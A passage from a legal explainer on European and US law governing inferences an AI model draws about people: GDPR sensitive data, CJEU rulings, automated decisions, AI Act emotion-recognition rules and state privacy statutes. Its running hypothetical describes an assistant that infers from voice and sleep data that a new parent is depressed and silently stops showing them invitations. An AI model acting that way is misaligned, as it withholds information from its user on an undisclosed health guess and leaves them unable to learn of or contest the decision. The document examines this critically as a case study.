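The GDPR gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including health data. The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including partners' names. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* (2022) explains that a person went to court after the authorities sanctioned them for not filing a declaration.

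Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The CJEU held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data, because the extra protection covers facts that people can work out by comparison or deduction. It rejected a narrower reading for health data too. An inference such as "probably depressed" is a more direct statement about health than a partner's name is about sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so Meta couldn't avoid it by admitting that the inference was wrong.

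A company needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to process health data. For a consumer assistant, this would usually be explicit consent, and agreeing to "personalised help" is probably too vague to count. The parent can withdraw consent at any time and ask the company to erase the inference that they are depressed. This is their most useful right, because they don't have to prove the inference wrong.

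The law is less clear about when the raw recordings become health data. Almost any long record of someone's voice or sleep could reveal an illness. If that possibility makes the recordings health data, nearly every ambient assistant needs explicit consent before it starts recording, perhaps from bystanders as well. If they become health data only when someone draws the inference, a company can collect them first and ask for explicit consent later. The Lithuanian case doesn't answer this question because it was about publishing names online.

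The GDPR also gives people a right to object when a company relies on its legitimate interests, instead of consent, to process their data. After an objection, the company must stop the processing unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The parent might use this right to challenge an ordinary inference, such as one that they prefer short answers.

### Decisions that software makes alone

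The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to disclose more because of trade secret protection.

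The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this duty with a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because few people could understand either. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

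From such an explanation, the parent might learn that the assistant wouldn't have inferred depression if they had slept six and a half hours a night. That would reveal that the assistant hadn't allowed for the baby. But the parent probably can't demand the explanation, because leaving out an invitation is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

The parent would have a stronger case if an insurer refused them cover because of the label. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the court treated a credit score as itself a decision where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The assistant's developer might then owe the parent an explanation, even though it was the insurer that refused them. Small omissions are harder to challenge because each is too minor to meet the test alone, even though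 a hundred missing invitations may matter more to the parent than one refused phone contract.

### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Existing rights give people some control over the data that a company collects, but much less over whether its conclusions about them are justified. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt 2018, published in full in a law journal in 2019) proposes a new right to fill part of this gap. Its examples of troubling inferences include inferring susceptibility to depression from people's use of Facebook.

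Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The proposal would also let people challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

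The company would therefore have to justify assessing the parent's mental health through a microphone they turned on for reminders, and explain why depression is a reason to hide invitations. The reliability requirement could help the parent most. Suppose that 5% of users are depressed, and that the method detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it flags 40 of the 50 who are depressed and 95 of the 950 who aren't. Only 40 of the 135 people flagged (30%) are depressed, so it would be wrong to call a flagged user "probably" depressed. The parent could win this argument without any evidence about their own mental health, because it concerns the method, which researchers can test.

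*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that someone who waives their right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. This principle would undermine a legal right to challenge an inference. Under it, the parent couldn't claim that the inference violated their privacy, because they let the watch record their sleep. The principle is most convincing when people can foresee what others will infer, but few would expect a sleep record to affect their invitations. It also doesn't address inferences that can be harmful because they are wrong, even if they violate nobody's privacy.

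The proposal also has practical problems. A company can justify a fixed list of inferences in advance, but a language model can infer depression even if its developers never planned for it. To measure reliability, the company would need to know which users are depressed, so it would have to collect more health data. Regulators would have to decide what makes an inference "acceptable", and people disagree about that. And a method that is reliable on average may still be wrong about most new parents, so the company could meet the standard without resolving this parent's complaint.

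### The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work. If the parent's employer had supplied the assistant for use at work, inferring depression from the parent's voice would probably be illegal, even if the parent consented. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban wouldn't cover a system that detected only fatigue.

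Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal, but deployers must inform the people exposed to it, except for some systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. Deployers only have to tell people that the system is operating, so the parent might learn that the assistant analyses moods without learning what it concluded about theirs. The Act doesn't count people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the parent doesn't have to warn friends who come to dinner. The company might count as a deployer if it runs the assistant itself, but this is open to argument.

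The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, a term that covers bodily and behavioural characteristics. Smart glasses that use a cyclist's gaze to infer that the cyclist wants the next instruction might therefore fall under the duty to inform, even if the glasses never assess mood. But the examples in the Act's introduction are all emotions, such as happiness and shame, so regulators may interpret "intentions" narrowly.

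The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, but left the workplace ban and the duty to inform unchanged.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | None |
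| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An assistant on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from most of these duties until its developer significantly changes its design. Developers update assistants constantly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

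The duty to inform applies now, and the Commission has published guidelines on it, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the proposals were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect.

### California, Illinois and Washington

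The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the parent's rights depend on their state. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone, such as their psychological trends or predispositions. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general confirmed that a business must disclose inferences it generated itself if the person asks, though it may keep its algorithm secret.

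Changing the conclusion is harder. Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate information, but the business may weigh the evidence and ask for documents. If it refuses to correct health information, the parent can add a statement of up to 250 words to the record. The right to delete covers information the business collected from the consumer, which clearly includes the recordings but may not include a conclusion the business produced.

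California's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People subject to these decisions can obtain an explanation and, with some exceptions, opt out. Hiding invitations isn't one of the covered decisions, so the parent would face much the same obstacle as in Europe. California has also protected neural data since 2025, but its definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a voice.

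Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives people a stronger way to enforce their rights, because they can sue a company that collects their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry without first getting written consent. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. But a voiceprint is a pattern that can identify a speaker, and software that measures only how flat a voice sounds may not create one. The parent might therefore have a claim over how the assistant recognised their voice, but not over what it inferred from the way they spoke.

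Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closer to addressing the parent's problem. It covers biometric data and health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The parent could ask to see the conclusion or have it deleted, and could sue if the company broke the law, but the Act includes no right to correct the conclusion.

### When a right is hard to use

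All these rights are easier to use if the company has stored the inference. The assistant may infer depression while composing a reply and discard the inference a second later. The GDPR applies during that second, because using personal data counts as processing even if nobody stores the result. But when the parent makes a request, the company has no inference left to show, correct or erase. In California, a discarded inference may never have become part of a profile. An inference may also exist only as activity inside a neural network, like those TalkTuner displayed, and the company might not know it is there.

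The parent could ask for the assistant's log and notice that the invitations stopped the same week their sleep got worse, which is a reason to suspect an inference but doesn't prove one. They could also complain to a data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from a company. The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies to explain their systems and preserve data when it supervises an assistant whose developer also built the underlying model. These powers can prevent the loss of future evidence, but they can't recover an inference the assistant has already discarded.

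Requiring companies to log every inference would solve this problem but create a permanent file of suspected illnesses. That would conflict with the GDPR's principle that companies should keep only the data they need. A company could instead log only the inferences that changed what the assistant did, and delete them after a few weeks. The parent would have that long to find out why the invitations had stopped.

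Even a stored conclusion may be impossible to prove wrong. Depression has clinical criteria, so a doctor could assess the parent today, but that might not establish whether they were depressed three weeks ago. No comparable test exists for whether someone was frustrated on Tuesday morning. The parent would also have to give the company more health information to get a guess about their health removed.

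The parent's best options are therefore those that require no proof, such as withdrawing consent or asking the company to erase the conclusion. These can stop the assistant from acting on the inference, but they don't require the company to check whether it was wrong or whether the assistant makes the same mistake about other new parents.
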